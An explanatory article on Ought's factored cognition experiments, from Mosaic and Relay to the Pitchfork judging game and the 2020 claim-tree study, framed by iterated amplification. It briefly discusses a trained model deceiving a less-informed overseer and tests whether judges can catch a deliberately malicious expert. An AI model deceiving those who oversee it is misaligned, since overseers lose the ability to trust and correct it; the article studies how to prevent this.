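# The factored cognition hypothesis and Ought's decomposition experiments

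## What the hypothesis says and why IDA needs it

Factored cognition means doing complex cognitive work in small, mostly independent steps, where whoever does a step sees little of the whole problem. The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that people can do a wide range of hard cognitive tasks well this way. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, tested the hypothesis on human participants between 2018 and 2020.

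Ought's interest came from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board, had proposed a training scheme called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). IDA is meant to produce AI systems that can do work no person could demonstrate or check unaided, while keeping human judgment as the source of the training signal. It builds these stronger systems by combining many short pieces of human-like thinking. The systems can therefore do only what such pieces can accomplish together, and how much that is remains an open question.

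### What makes a task factored

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's main page, describes the pieces as "small and mostly context-free contributions" from individuals who do not know the big picture. For this to work, someone who knows nothing about the wider task must be able to solve each subtask, and the answers must combine into a good answer to the whole.

Ordinary teamwork doesn't meet the condition about context. Engineers who design a battery know that it will go into a car, and they use that knowledge whenever the specification leaves something out. Crowdsourcing usually doesn't meet it either. In the Polymath Project, where mathematicians prove theorems together online, everyone reads the same discussion and knows which theorem they are trying to prove. Paid piecework such as labelling images comes closer, since a worker may not know what the labels are for, but an organiser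 who understands the whole project has already divided up the work. Under factored cognition, people with little context also have to divide up the work.

Experimenters enforce the isolation with a context limit, which is a cap, in minutes or characters of text, on what one participant may see or do. It also matters that the participants are different people, because someone who writes every step unintentionally carries context from one to the next. Ought noted in mid-2018 that splitting a problem under true isolation might be harder than having one person write out the entire breakdown, and planned to measure the difference.

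One question in Ought's own set was how many cells are in a tiny frog. A participant can split this into two smaller questions, one about the volume of the frog's body and one about the volume of a typical animal cell. Neither answerer needs to know that the goal is to count cells. Suppose the answers are 20 cubic millimetres and 2,000 cubic micrometres (figures invented for illustration). A cubic millimetre holds a billion cubic micrometres, so the participant divides 20 billion by 2,000 and replies that the frog has about ten million cells.

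The same example shows how the two conditions can conflict. Suppose a third of the frog's volume is fluid and other material outside the cells. Whoever estimated the body volume answered correctly and had no reason to mention the fluid, but the final figure is 50% too high. A biologist working alone might have noticed this while thinking about bodies and cells together. In the factored version, somebody working within the context limit has to think to ask what share of an animal's body consists of cells.

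### Amplification and HCH

Ought introduced amplification with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to equally able and motivated copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes of its own time but runs so fast that you see its answer at once. You could do much more than you could alone, and Ought calls the result a one-step amplification of you. The step can be repeated by giving each copy 100 assistants, each of those assistants 100 more, and so on.

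HCH is the version of this with no limit on size. The name is recursive and stands for "humans consulting HCH". A person receives a question, may ask other people subquestions, and uses their replies to write an answer. Each of those people can delegate in the same way. HCH is an idealisation that nobody could build, but it is useful as a target for IDA. If IDA worked perfectly, the final system would answer questions as HCH does, so one can ask what HCH could do and whether it would be safe before considering the training.

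Ought's *Patchwork*, from 2018, is a command-line test bed for HCH. Each person sees a single workspace containing a question, a scratchpad and the subquestions asked so far. The person can ask a subquestion, rewrite the scratchpad, open a pointer or reply. A pointer is a short reference to something that may be very large, such as a book or someone else's long answer, and a participant can pass it on without opening it. Without pointers, nobody could ask a question about a novel in a sentence or two. Patchwork also assumes that the same workspace always leads to the same action. This is false of real people, but it lets the program store each action and reuse it when an identical workspace appears.

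These trees grow very fast as levels are added. If each person asks two subquestions and the tree runs ten levels below the original question, it contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 workspaces. At ten minutes each, that is about 341 hours of work for one answer. Twenty levels would take about 2.1 million workspaces and 40 years of round-the-clock work.

### Distillation

IDA avoids writing out the whole tree by training a model to answer the questions at the lower levels. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the simplest version. The user starts with a question Q that they cannot answer directly and a question-answering system Xₖ that is also too weak to answer it. In the amplification step, the user has Xₖ answer a set of simpler questions and combines the replies into a guess at the answer to Q. The distillation step trains a stronger system,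 Xₖ₊₁, to answer Q directly, using the user's guess in place of the correct answer. In the next round, Xₖ₊₁ answers the simpler questions, and the user can attempt harder ones.

Suppose X₀ imitates a person working alone and each question again produces two subquestions. X₁ learns from one person with two calls to X₀, so it imitates a tree of three workspaces. X₂ imitates seven, and X₁₀ imitates all 2,047. Yet each training example for X₁₀ requires only ten minutes of one person's work and two calls to X₉. For this to work, each model must faithfully copy the tree it replaces, because the mistakes of every earlier model carry over to X₁₀.

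Distillation can train a model by reinforcement as well as by imitating answers. The model proposes an answer, the amplified overseer scores it, and training favours answers with high scores. Stuhlmüller thought IDA would probably need reinforcement learning to be competitive, and he matched each kind of distillation to a kind of experiment on people. In factored generation, which corresponds to distillation by imitation, participants split up the task itself and build the answer. In factored evaluation, which corresponds to distillation by reinforcement, they split up the work of checking an expert's answer.

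There is some evidence that the training loop works when the task is known to be decomposable. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano et al., 2018) tested iterated amplification on small algorithmic tasks and compared it with ordinary training on the correct answers. The amplified system learned almost as quickly, but it used about twice the computation per question and needed tens of thousands of examples to learn how to decompose. The method is meant for tasks that an expert can decompose but cannot solve directly. The experiment assumes such an expert, so its good result is evidence about distillation and does not test the factored cognition hypothesis.

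IDA needs the hypothesis for its training data as well as for its reach. Recording people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts was the only concrete way Ought knew to turn thinking into training data. Ten-minute episodes are short enough to collect in bulk, and a model that imitates them takes steps of a kind people recognise and endorse. If some important kind of thinking cannot be split into such episodes, an IDA system will lack it, and developers will have a reason to train their systems some other way, with less assurance about those systems' goals.

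### Three claims in one

The hypothesis combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that small steps can in principle carry out any computation, the second is that people can find the right steps, and the third is that the result can compete with other ways of building AI.

The claim about computation has the best support. At the end of 2018 Ought reported a demonstration by its engineer Derek Elkins in Affable, the successor to Patchwork. Elkins used the lambda calculus, a notation from the 1930s in which everything is a function and the only operation is to apply one function to another. Spare as it is, it can express any program a computer can run. Elkins put the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two short expressions and answered it by hand, one workspace at a time:

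- (λx.x)(λy.y), which applies the function that returns its input unchanged to another copy of itself.
- (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), which takes two inputs and returns the first of them.

Elkins answered by following the CEK machine, a standard procedure for evaluating lambda expressions. It keeps track of the current expression, the values of the variables, and the work still to do, and uses a small, fixed set of rules to move from one state to the next. Affable stored Elkins's actions. After the two examples, it could evaluate every later lambda expression without human help, including exponentiation and programs that loop forever, so the examples must have used every rule. Elkins confirmed this by reading the stored actions as program code.

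So a finite number of small human actions is enough to automate arbitrary computation. If a tree of short workspaces fails at some problem, the reason would have to be that nobody in the tree could come up with the program that would solve it, not that the tree couldn't run that program. The demonstration doesn't show whether people in a tree could come up with such a program, because computer scientists had worked out the CEK machine decades earlier and Elkins knew it before starting. It also doesn't address how large the tree would need to be, and a correct procedure can still take far too many steps.

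Finding the steps is harder, and critics doubt that people can do it well. For example, a student who reaches a problem in the middle of a mathematics textbook has spent weeks on easier ones and has built up concepts and hunches that are difficult to put into words. A crowd of strangers with 15 minutes each would need to replace this knowledge with written definitions and intermediate results, and someone would have to work out which ones to ask for. They might find the steps by using the tree for planning too. The first subquestion would be how to approach the problem, and the second would be what result that approach gives.

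Stuhlmüller had presented the project in talks in the spring of 2018 with examples much like the frog: arithmetic, rough numerical estimates and simple causal reasoning. In a comment later that year, Stuhlmüller admitted that these involved "a bit of a sleight of hand", because they split up particular problems whose structure a person can already see. For problems far beyond the person in charge, the people writing the decompositions would in effect be specifying general methods for learning concepts and reasoning with them, which Stuhlmüller thought was harder to get right. This weakens the examples. Dividing a body volume by a cell volume is easy because biology and arithmetic have already supplied the concepts, but a system meant to outdo its human teachers can't rely on the concepts it needs already existing.

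Decomposition also has to compete with end-to-end training, which rewards a model for good final results however it reaches them. Stuhlmüller later said that it should match or exceed the results of end-to-end systems. By the time Ought was working with language models, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) were still cautious in *Iterated Decomposition*. They thought that composing a model's reasoning from visible steps had safety benefits but might need extra tools and infrastructure to perform as well.

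Christiano tried to state a demanding form of this claim exactly in *Towards formalizing universality*. Let A be a question-answering system such as HCH and let C be any computation, for instance a neural network in training. Write E_A for the beliefs that A's answers express, E_C for the beliefs one could reasonably read into C's behaviour, and E for the expectations of an onlooker. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

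E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)].

In words, the onlooker keeps trusting A no matter what else they learn about A and C. If they learn that A estimates a quantity at 60 and C estimates it at 80, they expect a value near 60. A is "ascription universal" if it dominates every C in this way when A is allowed to scale with C's complexity, ideally with only slightly more power than C.

The standard is high because C may have found its methods by trial and error. For example, a network trained on labelled pictures to recognise dogs may use cues that no person chose, and if those cues work, A has to know what they imply. Christiano sketched how HCH might do this in an easy case, where C has found some axioms and makes deductions from them. HCH follows the deductions, sees that the axioms make the training data probable, and concludes that the axioms are probably true. It thus reaches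 C's beliefs through steps that people can check. Christiano believed that the alignment of IDA largely depends on whether HCH has this property. An overseer that knows less than the model it is training could miss the model's attempt to deceive it, but an observer who thinks A is universal does not expect C to deceive A.

Christiano expected HCH to fail if its members had to handle inputs of any size and complexity, since people shown arbitrary material are likely to behave badly at some point. He proposed limiting each person to a range of inputs small enough to handle sensibly. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they take in a lot at once, and this limit prevents them from using it. *Towards formalizing universality* calls the problem subtle and probably manageable, and presents its definition as preliminary.

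Ought could test whether a group under context limits can recover the ability of one person who has time to think, but no experiment on a few dozen volunteers could establish anything like universality. Even a clear positive result would have left most of IDA still to build, as Stuhlmüller made explicit in the same list of corrections to the 2018 talks. He described factored cognition there as a research question about whether and how complex tasks break into small, meaningful pieces. It is not an alignment method by itself, because someone would still have to say how to train aligned systems on the pieces. The answer to the question would also interest people who only want better tools for delegating their work.

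## Experiments in splitting tasks and questioning experts, 2018–2019

In July 2018, Ought had almost no evidence about factored cognition. It had run only informal tests, with one user at a time, in Mosaic, a web app in which people build trees of questions and subquestions (Ought 2018). It planned to try groups of about five within two months, with a human manager assigning the pieces of work. By October 2019, it had tried three set-ups. Mosaic and the programming game Relay tested factored generation, and a question-and-answer game about album reviews tested factored evaluation.

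All of this was exploratory. Stuhlmüller said the early experiments were meant to get good feedback on the set-up, which changed a lot from week to week. He thought scaling up any of the early versions would have been a mistake, because it is easy to do busywork that is irrelevant to the question being studied.

### Mosaic

Distributing the work by hand was harder than Ought had expected, so the web developer Zak Miller wrote an automatic scheduler for Mosaic. The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, spread effort evenly across the main questions, and made sure people resolved subquestions before the questions above them.

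In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on AI alignment) and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including some time discussing strategy. In six of the sessions the group answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Every session except the last had time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace. Participants could use that time themselves or give some of it to a subquestion.

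The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, around twelve times as long. If those hours are clock time, the increase in total working time was even larger, because several people were working at once. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

The 90-second limit forced people to delegate, since it was barely enough time to read an SAT passage. But it also made them frantic, and Ought suspected that this made the task harder than necessary. When someone runs out of time, it is hard to tell whether the step needed more context or the person just typed slowly. Ought came to prefer limiting text instead, for example by letting each workspace take in and send out at most 400 characters. Under that limit, participants can think about a few sentences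 for as long as they like but still can't see the whole problem.

Ought introduced oracles to deal with the size of the trees. An oracle is a participant with full background information and no time limit, who directly answers the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. For example, a subquestion might be what happens in the second paragraph of a passage. Everyone expects that people could answer this by splitting it further, so watching them do it would teach little. The oracle answers it at once, and the other participants work on the branch that looks difficult. This relies on somebody correctly judging which branches are safe to skip. If people would have failed on a branch that looked easy, the oracle's answer hides the failure.

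Participants also lacked shared habits, such as a settled view on whether someone with time left in the budget should use it up or give it back. In its earliest internal trials, Ought had asked people to leave some of their time unused or to avoid opening too many pointers. It dropped these requests and let participants do anything the app allowed, which was simpler and left the software to enforce isolation.

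Ought hesitated to draw conclusions, but tentatively judged that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The participants had not yet learned to solve SAT reading questions reliably, but Ought was confident that they could with more practice and more time per question. This forecast covered only one type of question, which the group had been practising for weeks, and Ought thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the hard core of the problem.

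### Relay

Mosaic is built on the assumption that the work should form a tree of questions. The game Relay was designed without that assumption, to see what strategies people would come up with on their own. Buck Shlegeris, a programmer who had been reading Christiano's work on amplification, proposed the game, and Ben Goldhaber built the app and ran the experiment from September to November 2018.

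The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. One of the easier problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in an editor. A new player then took over the notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until someone produced an answer the website accepted.

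Players solved 4 of the 40 problems they started. Ought counted 98 users and about 47 hours of work at the end of 2018, while a 2020 write-up by Goldhaber and Owain Evans gives slightly higher figures of 103 programmers and 48 hours.

Most problems received too little work for four out of 40 to count as a clear failure. The 2018 count includes 281 attempts, or about seven per problem, for a total of 70 minutes each. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. So the average problem got roughly as much time as a single person would have needed, and 15 of the 40 got fewer than five turns. Since everyone expected a relay to be slower than one person, many of these chains had little chance of finishing.

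Some chains made real progress. On a problem called Prize Strings, the players built quickly on one another's work and had the correct answer after three attempts. On A Scoop of Blancmange, which asks for an area, the players made thirteen attempts and reached an answer that was off by one in the eighth decimal place. Project Euler didn't accept it, so it counts among the 36 failures.

The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one line of code. The problem, Pandigital Step Numbers, is to count the numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The players' program used a row of true-or-false marks to record which digits a number contained, and the faulty line marked the first digit as missing. The bug was still there when the last player finished. Finding such a bug usually requires understanding the problem and the program, and ten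 minutes wasn't enough for both. Ought also noted that players who didn't know each other found it hard to trust the code they inherited.

One participant later recalled that players sometimes spent a whole ten-minute turn reading a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. The most productive turns, the participant said, came when a previous player had left a well-defined job. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, the job was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the participant could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. This is a small success for factored cognition, because someone with partial knowledge had found a piece that a person with almost none could do.

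Players devised other ways to help their successors, such as restating the problem in simpler terms, writing tests for parts of the program, keeping lists of tasks, and using square brackets and strikethrough to mark which notes were worth reading. On one problem, several players spent their turns cleaning up the document. People usually needed several attempts to accept that they should leave the next player in a good position instead of pushing the solution as far as they could. Most players didn't play often enough to learn this.

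John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is sceptical of decomposition in general, passed on a much more negative account from another participant. According to this account, the document was mostly useless, people kept repeating each other's work, and eventually one player, supposedly the same one most times, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth's memory of the experiment is unreliable in places. He recalled turns of about five minutes, but wasn't sure, and he placed the experiment after the summer of 2019, although it ended in November 2018. Prize Strings also doesn't fit the account. But the more positive participant also reported trouble catching up, and with only four solved problems, one strong player could have been responsible for a large share of the successes.

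Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted something similar before anyone played. Shlegeris's proposal used a harder Project Euler problem, which asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to give exactly five cubes. Shlegeris was 75% confident of solving it alone in five hours. Shah predicted that a relay would be more than 50 times slower, taking over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 turns. Shah argued that explaining an idea to someone else is difficult even when the other person thinks exactly as you do. Shah was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, but thought the fifth player might well ignore the first four, see the answer, and leave instructions for the others to write the code.

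Shah was right that groups would struggle. But Relay didn't test the 50-fold figure, since even the longest chain stopped at 41 players. Every turn lasted ten minutes, so Relay also couldn't show how the slowdown depends on turn length, which Shlegeris had wanted to know. Shah later said that 30-minute turns would have made him significantly more optimistic.

Ought also didn't rigorously compare Relay with people working alone. That would have required players of similar skill to solve the same problems both ways, and each relay to run until it finished. The players' skill varied widely, and some couldn't have solved these problems under any conditions. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that, on Project Euler problems, Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work. Goldhaber said afterwards that they learned little about factored cognition from the result, because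 they couldn't separate the effects of the problems, the teams and the software.

Another reason Relay is weak evidence in either direction is that only the time limit restricted each player's context. Every player could see the original problem and everything earlier players had written, and nothing required them to produce subtasks that a stranger could do independently. A gifted player could therefore solve a problem in one turn, which counted as a success without any decomposition, while a stricter structure might have prevented failures where players got lost in the accumulated notes.

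### Why Ought moved to checking answers

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation. The tasks can look very similar. In factored generation, a participant might have to list all the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, the participant is told that one expert answered "dog" and another "cat", and has to pick the better answer.

One of Ought's four reasons for the switch was that there is no point in rebuilding experts' ability out of small steps if they can already answer a question well. The same applies to machine-learning systems trained end to end, provided that somebody can evaluate their output. Ought also expected that checking would often be easier than solving, as with a Sudoku.

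The size of the trees was another reason. Oracles could replace whole subtrees, but someone had to decide which subtrees to expand. Ought considered giving that choice to an adversary, who would win by finding a case where decomposition fails. Combining expert answers with an adversary in this way is already close to factored evaluation.

The last reason concerned training. Factored generation gives a model examples to imitate, but the examples don't determine how bad the model's output will be when it can't imitate them exactly. Factored evaluation scores whatever the model does.

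The Sudoku comparison makes the new approach look easier than it is. Anyone can check a finished grid against a few fixed rules, but an answer about a long text can only be judged against that text, which the person checking could not see in Ought's next experiment. After the switch, a good result would show that people with little context can supervise an expert, which IDA needs if it trains models by reinforcement learning. It would not show whether such people could have done the expert's work by dividing it among themselves.

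### The Pitchfork game

To create a situation in which experts know much more than the person judging them, Ought let only the experts read a text. Stuhlmüller said in a June 2019 talk that this design had taken about six months of iteration.

The main version used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. The judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of the album, but could read at most 650 characters (about a hundred words). Two experts, one honest and one malicious, had read the whole review, and each proposed an answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions before choosing.

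Both experts answered each of these questions too, so the judge needed to know which reply to trust. Ought passed that decision to a new judge, who saw only the subquestion and the two replies and could ask six questions of their own. The process ended when a judge felt able to choose without asking anything. The experts could not lie about quotations or where in the text they came from, but they could quote selectively. For example, a malicious expert might quote a line of the reviewer's praise for the band's previous album, and the judge would have to think to ask which album it referred to.

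In his talk, Stuhlmüller followed one line of questions through a version of the game that used the Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk. This was a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The root question was whether the project could have worked. One expert said it had fundamental problems, and the other said it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Both answers sound plausible to someone who hasn't read the article.

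1. The judge asks for the best argument for preferring one answer to the other. The reply is that the television programme *MythBusters* proved that people can build a boat out of pykrete, which seems to favour the second answer.
2. The judge asks how strong this argument is. One expert calls it strong, and the other replies that there are claims that refute it.
3. A new judge has to choose between these replies, and asks whether the presenters doubted that the method would work at full scale, and whether such doubts would really refute the argument.
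4. On the question about the presenters' doubts, one expert quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof. The other quotes a passage in which the presenters built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way.

A judge who knows nothing about Habakkuk can see that the passage about the aircraft carrier answers the question and the one about bulletproofing doesn't. That choice then settles the higher-level choices. Because the presenters had doubts about scale, the small boat is poor evidence that an aircraft carrier would work, and the judge at the top has less reason to believe that the commanders were the only obstacle.

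Ought told the honest expert to be as accurate and helpful as possible, and the malicious one to write answers that seemed plausible but that any reader of the full article would recognise as wrong. Only the malicious expert's reward depended on the outcome. Stuhlmüller said that, for the moment, Ought relied on the honest participants to do the right thing. The game therefore tested whether judges could recognise honest answers, but not whether the judging would give a self-interested expert a reason to be honest, which was the long-run aim.

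A few wins for the honest expert would not have proved much. Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter that the judge has to pick the honest answer however capable the malicious expert is, and that human players may never find the best way to deceive. Ought gave the malicious expert extra advantages to compensate.

By October 2019, more than 60 people were working on Ought's experiments, for a total of over 150 hours a week. They ran into the same difficulty as the Mosaic groups. In an extreme case that Ought described, a single tree had been running for over two months without answering the root question. It contained 42 subquestions, and 22 participants had worked through 195 assignments on it. A tree can easily grow this large under the rules. If the first judge asks six questions and the judge of each of those asks six more, the tree already has 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions.

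An unfinished tree doesn't show whether the honest answer wins, so Ought introduced a variant called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed on a single path through the tree to explore and accepted each other's answers everywhere else. This reduces a tree with six branches at every level to one question per level. The variant gives the right result only if the honest expert can find the decisive disagreement. If the malicious expert's answer depends on several small distortions in different branches, the honest expert can challenge only one of them.

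Ought had hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge as people played and saw who won. Participants did propose some:

- Split each answer into separate claims and ask the experts for evidence on each.
- Ask the experts how probable it is that each answer is the better one, and which parts of it are likely to mislead.
- Always begin by asking what procedure the judge should use to decide, and then follow it.
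- Have the experts set out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format at the start, and check the two arguments.

Ought found none of these sufficient on its own. Many of the players' strategies were too specific to the rules of the game or to album reviews, while Ought wanted methods that would carry over to open-ended questions. Its own staff also found it difficult to devise such methods. Ought concluded that the job needed a few people working on it for long stretches, preferably with a background in probability and logic. This bears directly on the claim that people can find the right steps, because dozens of motivated players, with feedback on whether they had won, did not converge on a reliable way to question two experts about an album review.

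Malicious experts also won some games because a judge or an honest expert misread something. To address this, Ought proposed ensembling, in which several people do the same subtask and vote on the result. This helps with mistakes that people make independently, but less when a misleading answer fools most of them in the same way.

In October 2019, Ought said it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, even for reading comprehension. Shah thought the work was clear progress but still too exploratory for any big takeaways. Ought decided that its employees would now design the strategies themselves and test them in small stages, starting with trees one layer deep. In its next experiment, judges checked individual steps of an argument that an expert had written in advance.

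## Judging arguments one step at a time: the 2020 report

Ought published the results of that experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and three colleagues. An expert wrote each argument in full before any judging began, so judges could not keep opening new branches as they had in the Pitchfork game. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), Saunders had proposed a version of this idea, called Factored Justification, during that game.

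### Claim trees

For each trial, Ought randomly selected a film review by the American critic Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which it was. Ought treated the expert's judgment as the correct answer when it scored the results.

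The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, even when the claim was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, challenged each step with rebuttal quotations, which might show that the first expert had taken a line out of context. The second expert could only quote the review, and couldn't explain what the quotations were supposed to prove.

Ought prepared three versions of each tree:

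- At depth 0, judges saw the root claim and nothing else.
- At depth 1, they saw the root claim with 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttal quotations.
- At depth 2, the expert supported the root claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the root claim with the subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true.

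A full review might be 5,000 characters long, so a depth-1 judge saw about 8% as much text as the experts. Judges gave each estimate as a credence, a probability between 0% and 100%, and explained it in writing.

Ought contrasted this with debate, a related alignment proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, in which the judge usually reads the whole exchange before choosing a winner. In Ought's depth-2 trees, each judgment covered only one step, so a fixed rule turned the judgments into a verdict.

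### One failed step rejects the claim

At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their credences by taking a percentile. For example, if four judges gave 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, using linear interpolation. A step counted as valid if the result was above a chosen threshold. Low percentiles give more influence to the most sceptical judges.

The root claim counts as true only if every step is valid. This "weakest-link" rule suits Ought's main priority of avoiding accepting false claims. An expert arguing for a false claim has to include an error somewhere, and the judges can reject the claim by finding that one error.

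A true claim is rejected if judges wrongly reject any one of its steps. Suppose a tree has four sound steps, and judges wrongly reject each one 10% of the time, independently of the others. The claim is accepted with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Now suppose one of the four steps is bad and judges catch it 70% of the time. The false claim is accepted only if they miss the bad step and also accept the three sound ones, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9³, or about 22%.

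True claims are much less likely to survive in larger trees. Ought hoped to eventually use depth-5 trees to settle claims that depth-2 trees can't. If every claim rests on three others, a depth-2 tree has 1 + 3 = 4 steps and a depth-5 tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121. At the same 10% error rate, a true claim would survive all 121 steps about three times in a million. For it to have a 90% chance, judges could wrongly reject no more than about one sound step in 1,150. Under this rule, greater depth helps only if the smaller steps are also far easier to judge.

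The rule also treats every subclaim as essential. When an argument offers several independent reasons, any one of which would be enough, each extra reason gives judges another chance to reject a true conclusion. The rule can also accept a false conclusion, because it doesn't account for how doubts accumulate. If four steps each score 80%, they all pass a threshold of 50%, but the chance that all four hold is only 41% if the doubts are independent.

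### Results

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. At depth 2, the average tree had 4.2 steps and the average step had 7.5 judgments.

Judges who saw only the root claim couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Their median credence was 50% for both, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. General knowledge of films and film reviews therefore can't explain any success at the other depths.

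Ought measured success in three ways. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. Recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts. Accuracy is the share of all claims that it classifies correctly. Since precision mattered most, Ought searched at each depth for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 0.80.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
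|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought said it restricted the analysis to 49. The two extra trees make little difference to the scores.

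At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true. But it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, so its accuracy was only 0.69. Calling every claim false would score about 0.51.

Even these figures are probably too favourable, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. The depth-0 column gives a rough idea of how much such a search can achieve by luck. Judges there had no evidence, yet the search still found a setting with perfect precision. It accepted only two claims, and both happened to be true. Nine or ten correct acceptances are harder to explain by luck, so the arguments probably did help the judges. To measure how much they helped, Ought would have needed to test the same settings on new trees.

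The results don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1. With the best settings, depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim, in a slightly smaller set of trees. The comparison between depths matters more for IDA than the absolute scores do, because IDA depends on people being able to check longer arguments by dividing them further. Ought considered this comparison among the most interesting subjects for follow-up work.

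The scores also varied greatly with the settings. At depth 2, the 1st percentile with a threshold of 29% gave a precision of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.67. The 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gave a precision of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision was again 0.60, and the method accepted only a quarter of the true claims. For comparison, accepting every claim would give a precision of 0.49.

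The choice of settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. The average credence was above 50% for most steps, even where the expert had deliberately written a false claim. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but there was no false claim that nearly everyone recognized as false. Because many judges made the same mistake, ensembling them by averaging their credences would have let more false claims through.

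Ought's best depth-2 setting got around this by relying on the most sceptical judge. With seven or eight judgments on a step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgment. The average tree had about 32 judgments, and a single one well below 23% was enough to reject the root claim, which helps explain why the method rejected so many true claims. The verdict also depended on how many people judged each step, because the lowest of ten judgments will usually be lower than the lowest of four. Ought didn't hold that number constant.

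A more lenient rule applied to the same data rarely rejects a true claim. At the 25th percentile, the weakest step scored below 25% in nine trees with false root claims and in only one with a true root claim. Rejecting only those ten trees would still accept the other 16 false claims. Judges therefore recognised some bad arguments quite clearly, but they could reject most of the others only by also rejecting many good arguments.

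### Where the judgments went wrong

To understand the errors, Ought reviewed the depth-2 trees using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. It counted 9 false claims accepted and 12 true claims rejected, but the precision and accuracy it reported for this setting imply 8 false acceptances.

In eight of the nine, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One root claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The expert supported it with four subclaims:

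- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about the interpretation of Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four subclaims can be true while the root claim is false, because none of them specifies what excited the reviewer, which was the film's artistic treatment of history. The flaw was in the step from the subclaims to the root claim, and the second expert couldn't point it out directly using only quotations from the review.

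This fault looks fixable. One sentence noting that the subclaims never connect the excitement to the politics would probably have alerted the judges. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals as claims, which could have their own supporting quotations and rebuttals. It also blamed the complexity of individual steps in eight of the nine trees, an awkward finding for a method meant to make each step easy, and suggested dividing those steps further.

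Another false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the activists are "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film is "a movie about slumming brats". These lines come from Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's review of *The East* (2013) on Ebert's website, so Ebert did not write all of the reviews. The film is about an anarchist cell. Vishnevetsky complains that it reduces their politics to family grievances, and he uses "kids" and "brats" as insults. A judge who sees only the two quotations can reasonably take them literally.

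Ought described the general problem with two probabilities. Let S be a false claim, q a short quotation and t the full text. In many trees,

P(S | q) > 0.6, while P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The quotation makes the claim likely, and the rest of the review makes it very unlikely, but no 200-character extract has the same effect as the whole. Suppose the supporting quotation makes a false claim 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1), and the rest of the review contains six independent hints that each halve the odds. Someone who reads everything would put the odds at 1 to 16, or about 6%. If the rebuttal has room for only one hint, the judge would put them at 2 to 1, or about 67%.

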